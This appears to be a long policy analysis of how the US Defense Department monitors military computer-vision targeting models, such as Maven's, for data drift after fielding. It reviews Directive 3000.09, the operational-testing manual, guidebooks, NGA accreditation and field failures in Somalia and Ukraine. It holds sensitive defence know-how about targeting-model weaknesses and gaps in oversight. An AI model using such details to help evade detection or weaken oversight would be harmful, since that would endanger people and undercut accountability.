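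Running the monitor on the drone avoids the link but takes computing power from the detector. Almansour and Tonguz found that the speed of a drift test depended on both the software library and the hardware. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ran on an ordinary processor in both libraries but was faster in one, and the two tests that used a graphics chip were faster than those that didn't. They left out the time needed to collect the images and run the model, so a small drone would take longer to produce a warning than the times they reported. The drone must also carry the reference set, and a unit may not want to put sensitive images on a drone that the enemy could capture. D3M may suit this case because it needs no training data once monitoring begins.

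### Tools and their use

The Pentagon has funded work on this problem for several years. CDAO's *Test & Evaluation of AI Capabilities* (2022), a slide deck from the Chief Digital and AI Office, listed as an open question how to equip fielded systems for continuous monitoring. By the time of CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), the office was funding a set of testing libraries called the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, starting with image classification and object detection. One of these libraries, from the company ARiA and now called DataEval, measures drift between data sets. The slides state that testing "cannot stop at deployment", but they limit the programme to testing models rather than whole systems. DataEval supplies only the calculations, so a unit would still need software to collect the images, store the reference set and send the alarm to someone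 who can act on it.

The Software Engineering Institute, a defence-funded centre at Carnegie Mellon, has released a free toolset called Portend. According to the institute's blog on artificial intelligence engineering, it simulates drift and identifies which measures would detect it in use. A developer could, for example, add artificial fog to test images and see which signals change as accuracy falls. Choosing signals this way makes a monitor less likely to miss drift than choosing them by habit, but only for the kinds of drift that the developer thought to simulate. Army Research Laboratory staff have also worked with two Texas universities on drift in object detectors. *Detecting Concept Drift in Object Detection Models*, by Bateman, Schweitzer and colleagues, proposes combining software with human judgement.

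No public description of these tools names a fielded targeting model that uses them. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) found that research on the period after deployment is thin in general, with much more work on testing models in isolation. Public accounts of Maven's failures in the Philippines and Ukraine mention no automatic alarm. Maven may have monitoring that the Pentagon keeps secret, but the public evidence that drift alarms work comes from photographs, aerial scenes and tables of data, not from a targeting model in use.

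## What Defense Department guidance asks after fielding

No public account describes a specific fielded targeting model with a working drift alarm, yet Defense Department rules have called for monitoring of AI in weapons since at least January 2023. Those rules vary in legal force. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a Pentagon-funded information center, divide testing documents into instructions and manuals, which state what programs must do, and guidebooks, which explain how to do it. Directives rank above both and set policy. The department issues all of these documents and can change them without a vote in Congress.

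### Directive 3000.09

The highest-ranking document is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Directive 3000.09. It took effect on 25 January 2023, replacing a 2012 version, and binds the whole department, including the military services, the combatant commands and agencies such as NGA. It covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and attack targets without further human input, and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets that an operator has selected.

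The directive requires the service or agency that owns a weapon to provide for monitoring after fielding, to identify when changes to "the system design or operational environment" call for more testing. Moving a drone unit from desert to jungle changes the operational environment, so it can be a reason to test again even if the software hasn't changed. A separate rule covers changes to the weapon itself, such as a new version of the model. After the first operational test, testers must check that such changes haven't degraded critical safety features, as the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) directs.

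The monitoring is meant only to give enough confidence that the weapon will "continue to avoid unintended engagements" and resist interference by outsiders. An unintended engagement is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. A false detection can lead to one. Because a missed tank can't, the owner could arguably meet the monitoring rule even if the model's recall fell from 80% to 30% and it missed most of the enemy's tanks, as long as its precision held steady.

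Commanders have a duty that applies sooner, which is to use these weapons consistently with their design, testing and operator training, among other things. If testers flew a weapon's detector only over desert, using it over forest is hard to reconcile with that duty, and a commander could know this from the test report on the day of the move. But the directive doesn't specify how similar conditions must be to those in testing, so one commander might count scrubland at the edge of a desert as tested ground and another might not.

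Whether the directive covers a model that only suggests targets depends on what the model is attached to. The directive's glossary counts "cuing potential targets to operators" as a function of semi-autonomous weapon systems, provided that an operator decides which targets to attack. A detector that marks vehicles for the crew of an armed Reaper fits that description. But the directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover the same detector when NGA runs it on satellite images, or when a unit runs it on video from an unarmed ScanEagle. The detector could make the same mistakes in all three cases, and in each case a mistake could lead to a strike.

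The Maven Smart System is a harder case, because a user can go from a detection to a strike order in the same software. One could argue that such software is part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the department's general dictionary. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the kill chain itself, the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system would require a new definition. If so, the directive's current text is a poor basis for claiming that it covers Maven. People also routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous systems in public debate, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

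The directive's clearest language on drift does not apply even to a targeting aid that counts as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. Most autonomous weapons need the approval of three senior officials before fielding, and those officials must verify that monitoring is in place for "changes in operational environment, data inputs, and use". "Data inputs" is the closest the directive comes to naming data drift. A modified version of an approved weapon needs new approval if its intended environments or targets are substantially different.

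Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review because an operator chooses the targets, but that safeguard does little about objects the model misses. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the general monitoring duty, so a weapon fielded under it would still need some way to detect drift.

The directive's definition of fielding includes prototypes as soon as they go into operational use, and excludes only tests, exercises and experiments. The "minimally tested systems in hot wars" that Colonel Cukor wanted for Maven would therefore count as fielded if they were weapon systems.

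### The operational-testing manual

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets out how to conduct operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mentions drift by name. It took effect on 9 December 2024, the same day as its parent policy, Instruction 5000.98, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024). Program managers and test organizations across the department must follow the manual, whichever purchasing route a program takes.

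The manual applies to more systems than the directive because it isn't limited to weapons. It defines an AI-enabled system as any software, hardware or tool that runs wholly or partly on AI, which seems to include a detector that marks possible targets for an analyst. The scope mentions algorithms that "enable autonomous decision-making", but given the broad definition, that phrase is a weak basis for exempting a detector on the grounds that it makes no decisions.

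The manual focuses on supervised learning, or training on labeled examples, which is how developers build detectors. It excludes generative AI until testing methods for it mature. In the Maven Smart System, it would therefore apply to the vision models but not to the language model Claude.

The program manager must do much of the work before fielding. The manager has to write a maintenance plan that includes the criteria that will trigger new operational tests and reports on performance after fielding. The test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the system's design or environment, and list the performance measures that need re-evaluation as sensors, data feeds and the threat change. A program that had done this for the Philippines would have had a written reason to retest before its first flight there.

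After fielding, the test organizations must also support the evaluation of changes in effectiveness, whether from "intentional model updates or model drift". They must support monitoring of the fielded system as well. The manual's examples include automated alerts, a way to disengage the system, and the ability to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The most direct requirement on drift is to enable "timely detection of data drift."

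The manual doesn't define "timely" or "data drift", although its glossary defines data poisoning. Its verbs are also vague enough that a test organization might "support" monitoring and "enable" detection by delivering software that nobody in the unit ever switches on. The manual gives the duty to testers and program managers and doesn't assign any daily task to the unit that flies the drones.

The manual's rules on test data are stronger. Testers must keep an independent set of images that developers never see. The set must include examples unlike the training data, to show how the system performs in diverse and changing conditions. The manual also suggests measuring how closely a test set resembles the place where the unit will operate. That measurement could have shown that a desert test set was a poor guide to performance in a jungle before anyone computed a score. However, testers can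 only collect images for conditions they have thought of, and improvised armor or a new kind of decoy may appear after the test set is finished.

Test strategies must include metrics such as accuracy, precision and recall. The manual defines accuracy as the percentage of correct predictions. That measure is nearly useless for search, so the requirement to report recall matters. The manual does not require programs to report false detections per square kilometre, so a program could still report a misleadingly high precision.

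Operational testers have to examine whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it "exits the expected performance envelope", and whether they can recognize and react to unexpected behavior. Those are the right questions to ask about drift, but a unit's answers can change over time.

An analyst who has relied on a model for a year may have lost practice at searching images unaided, a problem known as deskilling. The manual doesn't mention it, but testers could reasonably treat it as a change in effectiveness during operations, since the manual has them judge the people and the software together. The directive requires periodic reviews of training and doctrine, so that operators and commanders understand what a weapon can and cannot do. An analyst might learn from such a review that the model does badly in snow without being tested on whether they can still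 find a tank in snow unaided.

### The guidebooks, and why testing has to continue

Advisory documents give the clearest reason for testing after fielding. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) advises government teams that test AI during development, and it covers models of the kind Maven uses. It says traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components because a model's output can be unpredictable and can change with small changes in the input. Models are also opaque, have enormous numbers of parameters and depend in complicated ways on their training data. These problems, along with rapid changes to the systems, make it harder for testers "to generalize results from particular tests".

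Engineers can fire an artillery shell at a few elevations and use the physics of flight to calculate its range at the elevations in between. They can also calculate the effect of thinner air at a new site. Nobody has an equivalent theory for vision models, so engineers can't calculate a model's recall over forest from its recall over desert.

Testing a model in every condition is impractical. For example, five kinds of terrain, four seasons, four levels of light, five kinds of weather, four altitudes and three cameras make 4,800 combinations. With 100 labeled vehicles for each, testers would need 480,000 labeled vehicles. In practice, a program tests some of the combinations and fields the model without knowing how it performs in the rest.

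Experiments find patterns, such as the benefit of training on more than one climate zone, but these patterns can reverse. In Shaya's radar tests, a tester who assumed that more data for an angle would help every vehicle would have been badly wrong about the poorly covered types, and only a test could have shown the error.

The guidebook also recommends formal methods, which check a system with rigorous mathematics, as a supplement to physical tests. Formal methods can in principle prove that a model's output won't change if each pixel changes by less than a certain amount. But proving how well a model performs in forests would require a mathematical description of every possible forest image, which nobody has, so the effects of drift have to be measured by testing in the new conditions.

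The guidebook describes a shift from separate test events to testing throughout a system's life, including "continuous validation of fielded" systems that are built by agile development or can learn. An ordinary detector with fixed weights does not learn in use, but it still fits this description because vendors update it periodically. Because the guidebook is guidance, it does not require anyone to carry out this validation.

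The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) is more direct about the gap, warning that opaque software and AI components "lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios". The guidebook is explicitly "not a directive", and it excludes human decision aids that do not physically act. It would therefore apply to a drone boat that steers itself towards ships its own camera has found, but not to a detector that puts marks on an analyst's map.

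For the systems it covers, the autonomous-systems guidebook includes testing after the military has accepted them, during operations and sustainment. It also recommends runtime assurance, in which simpler and more trusted software monitors the complex software and takes over if it exceeds set limits. A drone boat whose ship detector became erratic could stop or return home. A detector that marks tanks for analysts has no such simple substitute. If it becomes unreliable, people have to search the images by eye, and the unit may have adopted the model because it had too few people to do that.

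### The AI office's frameworks and toolkit

The Chief Digital and AI Office, now the Super Intelligence Office, published testing frameworks in 2024 that give advice on planning a test program. They divide the work into four areas: the model, its integration with other systems, the people who use it, and the operational test. The February 2025 guidebook summarizes them for developmental testers. For drift, the most useful part of this division is the separation of the model from its users, because analysts may stop checking the marks of a model that scores as well as ever, or catch most of the errors of one that has drifted.

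The office's Responsible AI Toolkit, released in November 2023, is a set of online questions and tools for project teams. Its assessment starts with setting up a project and ends with continuous monitoring to detect problems. The toolkit is voluntary by itself, but the Department of Defense manual on operational testing requires testers to fit their work into the responsible-AI life cycle "as established in the RAI toolkit" and to consult the toolkit for specifics on the department's ethical principles. A test team bound by the manual would struggle to justify ignoring the monitoring step, though the manual doesn't make each of the toolkit's questions a requirement.

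Two of those ethical principles, which the defense secretary adopted in February 2020, are relevant to drift. "Reliable" means that an AI capability has explicit, well-defined uses, and that testing continues "within those defined uses across their entire life cycles". If a program defines a model's use as finding trucks in desert, the principle does not assure that the model will work in forest. "Governable" includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. The directive repeats both principles, so weapon programs must follow them as policy even where the toolkit is optional.

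### One model, from desert to forest

None of these documents lists all the steps, in order, for a unit whose operating conditions change, but a reader can piece together a sequence from them. In this invented example, a program has built a model that finds trucks in drone video.

The program first records the conditions in which it tested the model. The test flights took place over open desert, in daylight, at 2,000 to 4,000 m, with one type of camera, and the model scored 80% for both precision and recall. The manual requires these facts in a "model card" and a "data card", short documents describing the model's performance and limits and the origin of its data. Good cards would also list conditions missing from the tests, such as trees, rain and night.

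Before fielding, the program manager sets limits on the model's use and criteria for retesting it. The manual requires these trigger criteria but leaves their content to the manager. For example, the manager might allow a unit to use the model over open ground by day at the tested altitudes, and require a retest if the region, camera or season changes or if precision falls to about 60%.

The unit then moves to a forested country. On the first flight, software compares the drone's position with the tested region and raises an alert. During the first week, analysts also check a random sample of 36 of the model's marks and find that 20 are trucks. That is below the alarm level of 24 for a sample of this size, so precision has dropped.

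To measure recall, the test organization parks 100 of its own trucks at known positions, 40 on tracks and in clearings and 60 under trees. Over five days it flies the drone above them, then gives the video to both the model and a group of analysts.

| | On tracks and in clearings | Under trees | All trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 28 of 40 (70%) | 9 of 60 (15%) | 37 of 100 |
| Analysts | 34 of 40 (85%) | 12 of 60 (20%) | 46 of 100 |

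The breakdown supports a narrower decision than withdrawing the model everywhere, which a commander might do after seeing only its total of 37%. The model is somewhat worse than before on tracks and in clearings, but still useful there. It finds almost nothing under trees, and the analysts do little better, so the leaves are probably hiding the trucks from the camera and more training on the same kind of video would not help much.

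The commander therefore restricts the model to tracks and clearings, stops using it over closed forest, and tells staff not to treat unmarked woodland as empty. Reverting to an earlier version, as the manual suggests, would not help here because the earlier versions were also trained on desert footage. Reverting helps when an update is bad and the old version still works. A "safer mode" could help, for instance one that holds back every forest detection until a second analyst confirms it.

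The retest takes five days of flights, plus the time needed to find trucks, drivers and a safe place to park. Between the first alert and the end of the retest, the unit either uses a model that nobody has tested in forest or does without it. If the model is part of a weapon, the commander's duty to stay within tested use suggests doing without it. If it is an analysis tool outside the directive, the decision is left to local judgment.

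### What the texts leave open

The table sets out whom the directive and the manual make responsible for each step, and what they leave undecided.

| Step | Who is responsible | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Record tested conditions | Program manager and testers | How finely to describe terrain, season and light |
| Set limits | Program manager | Any figure for acceptable precision or recall |
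| Monitor | Owning service or agency, with testers' support | How often to check, and who in the unit reads the alerts |
| Retest | Operational test organization | The deadline, and whether use continues in the meantime |
| Restrict or withdraw | Nobody by name, for a model that only suggests targets | Who has the authority, and who can restore the model |

There is a good argument against a single numerical threshold, because a precision of 60% may be fine for a model that helps an analyst decide where to look but unacceptable for a weapon that attacks what it detects. The directive assigns the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but neither it nor the manual contains any thresholds. Under the current manual, "retest when the commander asks" might qualify as a trigger. A stricter rule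 could let each program choose its own number but require the program to write it down, name the person who accepted it, and explain any later change.

Deadlines for detecting drift matter more as targeting gets faster. At the pace of the Iran war, a unit that took a week to notice drift could have ordered many strikes with a degraded model. Programs could define "timely detection" separately for each type of operation, perhaps as an hour in such a campaign and a month in routine surveillance.

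Several parties could plausibly have the authority to switch a model off. For weapon systems, the directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate functions, so a drone crew could turn off an onboard detector. The manual calls for the ability to disengage a system but doesn't name who may do so. In Maven, the detection models and the display software have been under different organizations, and the vendors that maintain the models are outside both. An analyst can always ignore the marks or raise the confidence cut-off on one screen, but others among the system's more than 100,000 users may still be relying on the same model in the same conditions.

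Switching off a degraded model is not always safer, because a model that finds 30% of the tanks may be finding some that nobody else would have looked for. Whoever has the authority to switch it off would need to know how well the unit performs without it, but the Defense Department texts do not require anyone to keep measuring that after fielding.

### What was in force in December 2026

In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed January 2023 as the directive's latest update. According to CSIS, President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 of 5 June ordered a new version within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the reviews are meant to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and operational authorities, and that the memorandum will have a classified annex. As of early December,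 the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version. The department may have missed the deadline or issued changes without publishing them.

A rewrite could strengthen or weaken the monitoring rules. In a June letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid update and asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision "compresses test, evaluation, verification, and validation". In an annual review, the department could also name data drift explicitly or settle whether software that suggests targets counts as a weapon system. The memorandum's stated aim of keeping pace with AI would justify both changes.

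The operational-testing manual was probably still in force. DOT&E's web page *DoDI 5000.98 and DoDM Information* still presented it with its parent instruction in July 2026, and the Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no replacement for that instruction up to April. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E, which has lost staff since May 2025, promised to work with its partners to "reexamine and overhaul T&E policy, guidance, and manuals". In March 2026 the department was planning to revise its weapon-testing policies, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress.

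| Document | Date | Who must follow it | Covers a model that only suggests targets? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | January 2023 | Whole department | Only as part of a weapon system | Latest public text; replacement due 3 September |
| Manual 5000.101 | December 2024 | Program managers and test organizations | Very likely | Probably in force; revision planned |
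| Guidebook for AI-enabled systems | February 2025 | Nobody; advisory | Yes | No public replacement |
| Guidebook for autonomous systems | September 2025 | Nobody; advisory | No | No public replacement |
| AI office's testing frameworks | 2024 | Nobody; advisory | Yes | No public replacement |
| Responsible AI Toolkit | November 2023 | Nobody directly; the manual refers to it | Yes | Unclear since the office's renaming |

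### What Congress has required

Statutes outrank all of these documents, but they contain little about drift. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defense secretary to notify Congress within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act requires yearly reports, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Neither act requires monitoring detection models, and a tool that only suggests targets would not appear in the yearly reports.

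The act for fiscal year 2026 orders the department to set up a team to assess and oversee the AI models it uses, and to produce a common framework for those assessments by June 2027. The framework was not yet due in December 2026. If it covers models already in service, it could fill some of the gaps in the manual, such as how often to reassess a model and who sees the result.

The next act could go further by writing some of the directive's testing protocols into law. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported in June 2026 that the Senate's defense bill would do so, and Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported the committee's approval. Congress was still working on the annual bill in early December. If those provisions pass, the department could no longer drop the protocols by rewriting the directive. The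 provisions would probably also keep the directive's limits, in which case the statutory testing rules would cover a detector on an armed drone but not the same detector in an analyst's software.

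## How far the guidance is carried out

The Defense Department publishes little about how it checks vision models once units are using them, so outsiders can't easily tell how much of its guidance anyone follows. A unit that reports nothing about drift may never check for it, or may check every day and classify the results. Some of this secrecy makes sense, because an enemy who learned that a model misses vehicles under nets would use nets to hide its vehicles. There is less reason to withhold facts such as how many models have passed a review. The best evidence that the department has not done something comes from the few people with inside access who have said so.

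### Accreditation and model cards

NGA runs the best-documented scheme, the Accreditation of GEOINT (geospatial intelligence) AI Models. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, announced it as a pilot in August 2024. He was concerned about positive identification, meaning certainty about what a target is before anyone attacks it. DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new pilot program to standardize computer vision model accreditation* (2024) quotes him as saying that a mistake could lead to "some sort of an apology on behalf of our nation". He wanted the pilot to lead eventually to one set of standards for the whole department.

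Accreditation evaluates the "methodology and robustness" of the procedures developers used to build and test a model (NGA, 2024). Each model also gets a model card, which covers where the model may fail. If Maven's desert-trained models had come with such cards, a unit moving to the Philippines could have learned that nobody had tested the models over jungle. But a card can list only the weaknesses that developers looked for or could infer, and it helps only if it reaches the analyst. The Maven Smart System could display the relevant warning beside each detection, but whether it does is not public.

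NGA's accreditation scheme seems less suited to catching drift after approval. Its launch announcement does not mention expiry, renewal or monitoring of accredited models. A model with fixed weights could therefore stay accredited after its unit moved somewhere the developers had never tested it. The retest triggers in the operational-testing manual would have to cover that case.

By 21 May 2025 NGA had set its criteria for the cards and accredited two models. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, Whitworth (2025) said that NGA's Maven used one and that a partner in the intelligence community had developed the other. He did not name the models or say what they detect.

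One accredited model is probably a small part of Maven, since Maven's satellite surveillance tool alone uses many vision algorithms. In the same speech, Whitworth said Maven had 20,000 active users, more than four times as many as in March 2024. Maven's other models may still have passed tests outside the new scheme.

Whitworth told his audience that "we all want a report card", and called speed the best measure of how the year had gone. He said the delay in running Maven's models had fallen by 80% in a year. Running a model faster does not make it more accurate, and he gave no precision or recall figures, though he stressed that nothing in targeting matters more than telling combatants from non-combatants.

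NGA could measure precision by checking a sample of its detections, so their number is not a good reason to leave it unmeasured. NGA gets millions of detections a day, and checking just one million at ten seconds each would take about 2,800 hours. If it divided them into 50 groups by region, sensor and object type, analysts could check 36 from each group in a total of five hours. That would usually be enough to catch a fall in precision from 80% to 60% in any one group. NGA may already do something like this in secret. Recall would take much longer to measure.

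### After the Maven Smart System moved

According to CSIS, from 2022 NGA produced Maven's vision models while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the Palantir software. Feinberg's March 2026 memo moved oversight of the software to the AI office. It also made the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for authorizing the system and its cloud infrastructure to operate. That decision mainly concerns security, and a secure system can still fail to detect tanks in snow.

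The provisions that DefenseScoop reported do not cover the accreditation scheme. NGA referred questions about the handover to the Pentagon, which declined to answer, citing operations security. The scheme appears to have stayed at NGA and grown. In May 2026 the agency was running a "computer vision model accreditation campaign" that invited companies to submit their models to a 90-day process, according to SpaceNews' *NGA pushes AI adoption as demand grows for always-on intelligence*. Accreditation could help companies win government contracts. Later that month NGA (2026) invited companies to discuss upcoming AI work, including a contract to develop, test and field models.

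NGA has not said publicly how many models it has accredited since. In April 2026, its new director told a House subcommittee that analysts use Maven's computer vision to detect objects, but her testimony did not mention accreditation or model cards (Bredenkamp, *Defense Intelligence Enterprise Posture*, 2026). In May she announced that NGA was finishing a framework for its use of AI, which would align with the department's strategy (Breaking Defense, *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT*, 2026).

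Because one organization accredits models and another runs the display, a detection from a model that NGA never assessed could reach the map. CSIS describes a Palantir example in which the Maven Smart System took in detections from an outside AI system, so this is technically possible. The AI office may require accreditation or some other test for such models, but it has not publicly said so.

Models that troops make themselves are a harder problem. Whitworth described an NGA tool called GAMBLER that lets troops train a model for a particular need in hours or days instead of months. NGA has taken it to exercises in Germany and the Philippines, among other places. This could be a good answer to drift, but a 90-day review of each new model would cancel the time saved. Since accreditation covers methods of development and testing, NGA could approve the method once and require only a quick accuracy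 check of each model it produces.

### Testing staff and audits

The operational-testing manual relies on test organizations that have enough people and authority to do the work. A National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force lacked the authority. Nobody below the secretary and the chiefs of the Air and Space Forces could make the department-wide changes that AI testing needed. The Air Force had appointed a chief of AI testing in 2022, but the post lacked that power. The committee recommended appointing a general or senior civilian with the money and authority to act. Its finding is good evidence that the authority was missing, since the committee questioned officials directly, but it is three years old and doesn't cover NGA.

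The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, has shrunk since then. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut from 94 people to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior executive. He cited an internal review that had found the office doing redundant work that was not required by law and slowed the delivery of weapons. The department expected to save more than $300 million a year.

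The military services' own test organizations run most operational tests, so the cut to DOT&E's staff doesn't show that anyone cancelled a test of Maven. DOT&E oversees those tests and reports on them independently of the people who buy the weapons. It also wrote the manual that calls for timely detection of data drift, and it now has about half as many people to check whether programs comply. It promised an overhaul of manuals in its latest annual report, which gives program managers some reason to wait for the new text before writing a monitoring plan.

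Auditors could settle some of what is hidden, because they can read classified records. The Pentagon's inspector general evaluated how the Project Maven team monitored and managed its contracts in January 2022. GAO reported in April 2025 on the department's effort to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services, which now includes the Maven Smart System. According to CSIS, GAO found duplicated work and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". If that applies to vision models, one command could discover that a model fails over forest and another could still use it there. GAO did not examine the models, and neither office appears to have published an audit of their accuracy. An auditor could report how often units check for drift without releasing any accuracy scores.

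### Speed and its costs

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for the newest commercial models to reach the department within 30 days of their public release. It accepts the risks of imperfect alignment on the grounds that they are smaller than the risks of moving too slowly. It lists testing and certification among the possible obstacles to fielding, and sets up a group of officials who can waive requirements not set by statute.

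The 30-day target mainly concerns commercial systems such as language models, not detectors that vendors train for the military. The power to waive requirements could matter more for drift. The directive on autonomy in weapons and the operational-testing manual are both department policy, so officials could presumably waive their monitoring rules. It is not public whether they have done so for any vision model.

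There are serious reasons to field retrained models quickly. Suppose a vendor gets its first images of a snowy front on 1 December and needs four weeks to label them and retrain the model. A 90-day review would then end on 29 March, when much of the snow may have melted. Until then, analysts would use the old model or none, and soldiers could die because nobody saw a tank that the new model would have marked. Colonel Cukor made a similar bet on speed with Maven's early algorithms.

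The National Academies warned that treating AI requirements like hardware requirements would cause unnecessary delays. They praised Maven's early team for searching the military's list of approved requirements for ones that computer vision could meet, instead of writing new ones. A rigid requirement could cause testers to reject a system for missing a narrow specification, even if it did better than expected.

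But a hurried update can make a model worse at finding rare objects even as its overall score improves. Suppose trucks are 95% of the objects in a region and missile launchers 5%. An update raises recall on trucks from 70% to 80% and lowers recall on launchers from 60% to 30%. Overall recall rises from 69.5% to 77.5%, but the model now misses most of the launchers. In Shaya's radar experiments, extra training images similarly reduced performance on rare vehicles.

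The vendor could catch this failure in less than 90 days by running both versions on the same stored images before release. About 20 labeled launchers would usually be enough to reveal a fall from 60% to 30%. The National Academies' committee wanted this kind of regression testing, which checks that an update has not broken something that used to work, whenever anyone retrains a model. Stored images can't reveal a failure in conditions nobody has photographed, so the unit would still need to check a sample of detections after release.

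I would put the burden of proof on the people who want to release models quickly, because their argument depends on someone monitoring the models after release.

The public record doesn't show that anyone monitors Maven's fielded models for drift. A short review before release is reasonable if such monitoring exists. Without it, a fast release schedule spreads errors faster than anyone can find them.

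### The case for Maven doctrine

Emelia Probasco, the CSET researcher who studied the 18th Airborne Corps' use of Maven, argues that the system lacks doctrine, the military's written principles for how its forces should work, and so has no rule on how often to update it. She told DefenseScoop that formal training had not begun because Maven was not a program of record, an established program with its own line in the defense budget. Without that status, she said, the services had no signal to take on training and maintenance, and work on doctrine also tends to start when a program gains it.

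In his memo, Feinberg ordered the department to make the Maven Smart System a program of record by the end of September 2026. He promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards" and clear accountability for performance, but the passages that DefenseScoop published do not include the standards.

Probasco asks for more rules, but she also attributes much of Maven's growth to how little structure it had, and worries that its new status could stifle the people who improved it. A rule requiring updates on a fixed schedule could have that effect. A model used in an unchanged desert may need no update for a year, while one that has just moved to a forest may need one within a week. Every update also changes the errors that analysts have learned to expect. Doctrine could instead set the longest time a unit may go without checking accuracy, require an extra check after a change of region, season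 or sensor, and make sure users are told about each new version.

Before Feinberg signed the memo, the Army had already held a week of instruction for future trainers, on 23–27 February 2026, led by data officers, instructors from its staff college and staff from its Mission Command Center of Excellence. Mike Clowser, who leads the center's training plan for Maven, said the system was spreading so fast that "we need to deliver training as quickly as possible", according to the U.S. Army. Training can teach soldiers to question a detection, but instructors can't tell them when the model was last checked unless a rule requires the unit to record it.

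The Pentagon has not publicly answered Probasco's argument about doctrine. When DefenseScoop asked the military's commands about the transition, Northern Command said it expected no disruption and Transportation Command said it had no concerns. Most of the others declined to comment or referred questions to the Pentagon, which also declined.

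## What analysts and operators noticed, and what they could not

As far as outsiders can tell, users found many of Maven's failures themselves, some quickly. But users mostly judge a model by what it marks on the screen, and when it misses a vehicle, the screen looks normal.

### Somalia

At Baledogle airbase, the signs of failure were easy to see because the software's boxes flickered and surrounded nearly everything in view. Special operators disconnected the software, and Kraus quotes Manson as saying it "may as well have been in a closet". In Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), Manson said the early errors led to "fury and a lack of take up".

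According to *The AI that transformed American warfare* (2026), a review of Manson's book, algorithms in Somalia labeled clouds as flying school buses, and the next year in Afghanistan the software identified trees as people and rocks as buildings. Manson said on the radio that the models had first learned to recognize things like bridal veils and the tiers of wedding cakes. People can easily spot errors like these, so they probably do little harm beyond annoyance. Mislabeling an ordinary truck as a missile launcher is more dangerous and much harder to spot from above.

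The flicker was also a clue that the model was missing people. When a box disappears while someone is still walking across the picture, the viewer can see that the model has lost that person. Someone the model never detects has no box, so there is no flicker to notice. Software can hold each box in place for a moment after the model loses the object, which makes the video easier to watch but hides the losses.

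The Maven team responded by sending someone who understood drone-video analysis. Manson told Hendrix that this person effectively became free labor for the analysts, working among them and encouraging them to try the algorithms again. Together they adjusted how the results appeared, including whether to mark a person with an outlined box or a solid blob. A blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder, which a drone analyst would know to worry about but an engineer in California might not.

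Cukor expected early field use to improve the AI and, Manson reports, to give a new generation of fighters the trust and know-how to use it. Experience in Somalia partly supports this, because the display improved once people used it. But these benefits depend on users keeping the software running and reporting its problems. At Baledogle, users unplugged it, so they had no new errors to report until the specialist came.

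The analysts could also unplug the system and go back to watching video. Manson told Texas Public Radio that the team at first ran its algorithms during operations at forward bases without feeding the results directly into those operations. The 18th Airborne Corps' later targeting cell, with only about 20 people, would not have had that option.

### Ukraine

In early 2022 the cell supporting Ukraine noticed that the models were not marking tanks, a failure users would normally struggle to see. It probably helped that the cell already knew the tanks were there. A long Russian column was stuck on the road to Kyiv, and news outlets were publishing satellite photographs of it, so a map that showed no tanks on that road was plainly wrong. It is unclear from Manson's interviews what first alerted the cell, but the images it sent to the vendors for retraining were of this column.

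The cell also complained that the models confused wrecks with working tanks, an error people would notice in the ordinary course of their work. Someone checking whether a strike succeeded is already looking at the wreck and can see that the model has labeled it as if it were a working tank.

The Americans began by calling Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others to demand better algorithms, according to Bateman and Manson. Some of the calls came at two in the morning, Manson said in an interview with the public-radio program Fresh Air (2026), and while some people complained, others welcomed the chance to help Ukraine. This worked for a corps headquarters during a very closely watched war, but a small unit in a less prominent conflict might not get the same response from a vendor when its model starts missing trucks.

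The users also had trouble working out what was wrong. The system often took eight seconds to load, and it took a lot of investigation to trace the delay to the network, which sent data back and forth across the Atlantic as many as four times and sometimes lost pieces of it. A tank that the model missed and a tank whose detection got lost in transit look the same on the map, because neither is marked. Retraining fixes only the model's misses. Users can often tell that a system is failing, but they need engineers with access to the raw images and the network logs to find out why.

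*The AI that transformed American warfare* puts the models' success rate at 70% in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines. There is no public account of who noticed the failure in the Philippines or how. Somebody must have compared the models' output with trusted labels to get those percentages, so testers may have found the failure before users did.

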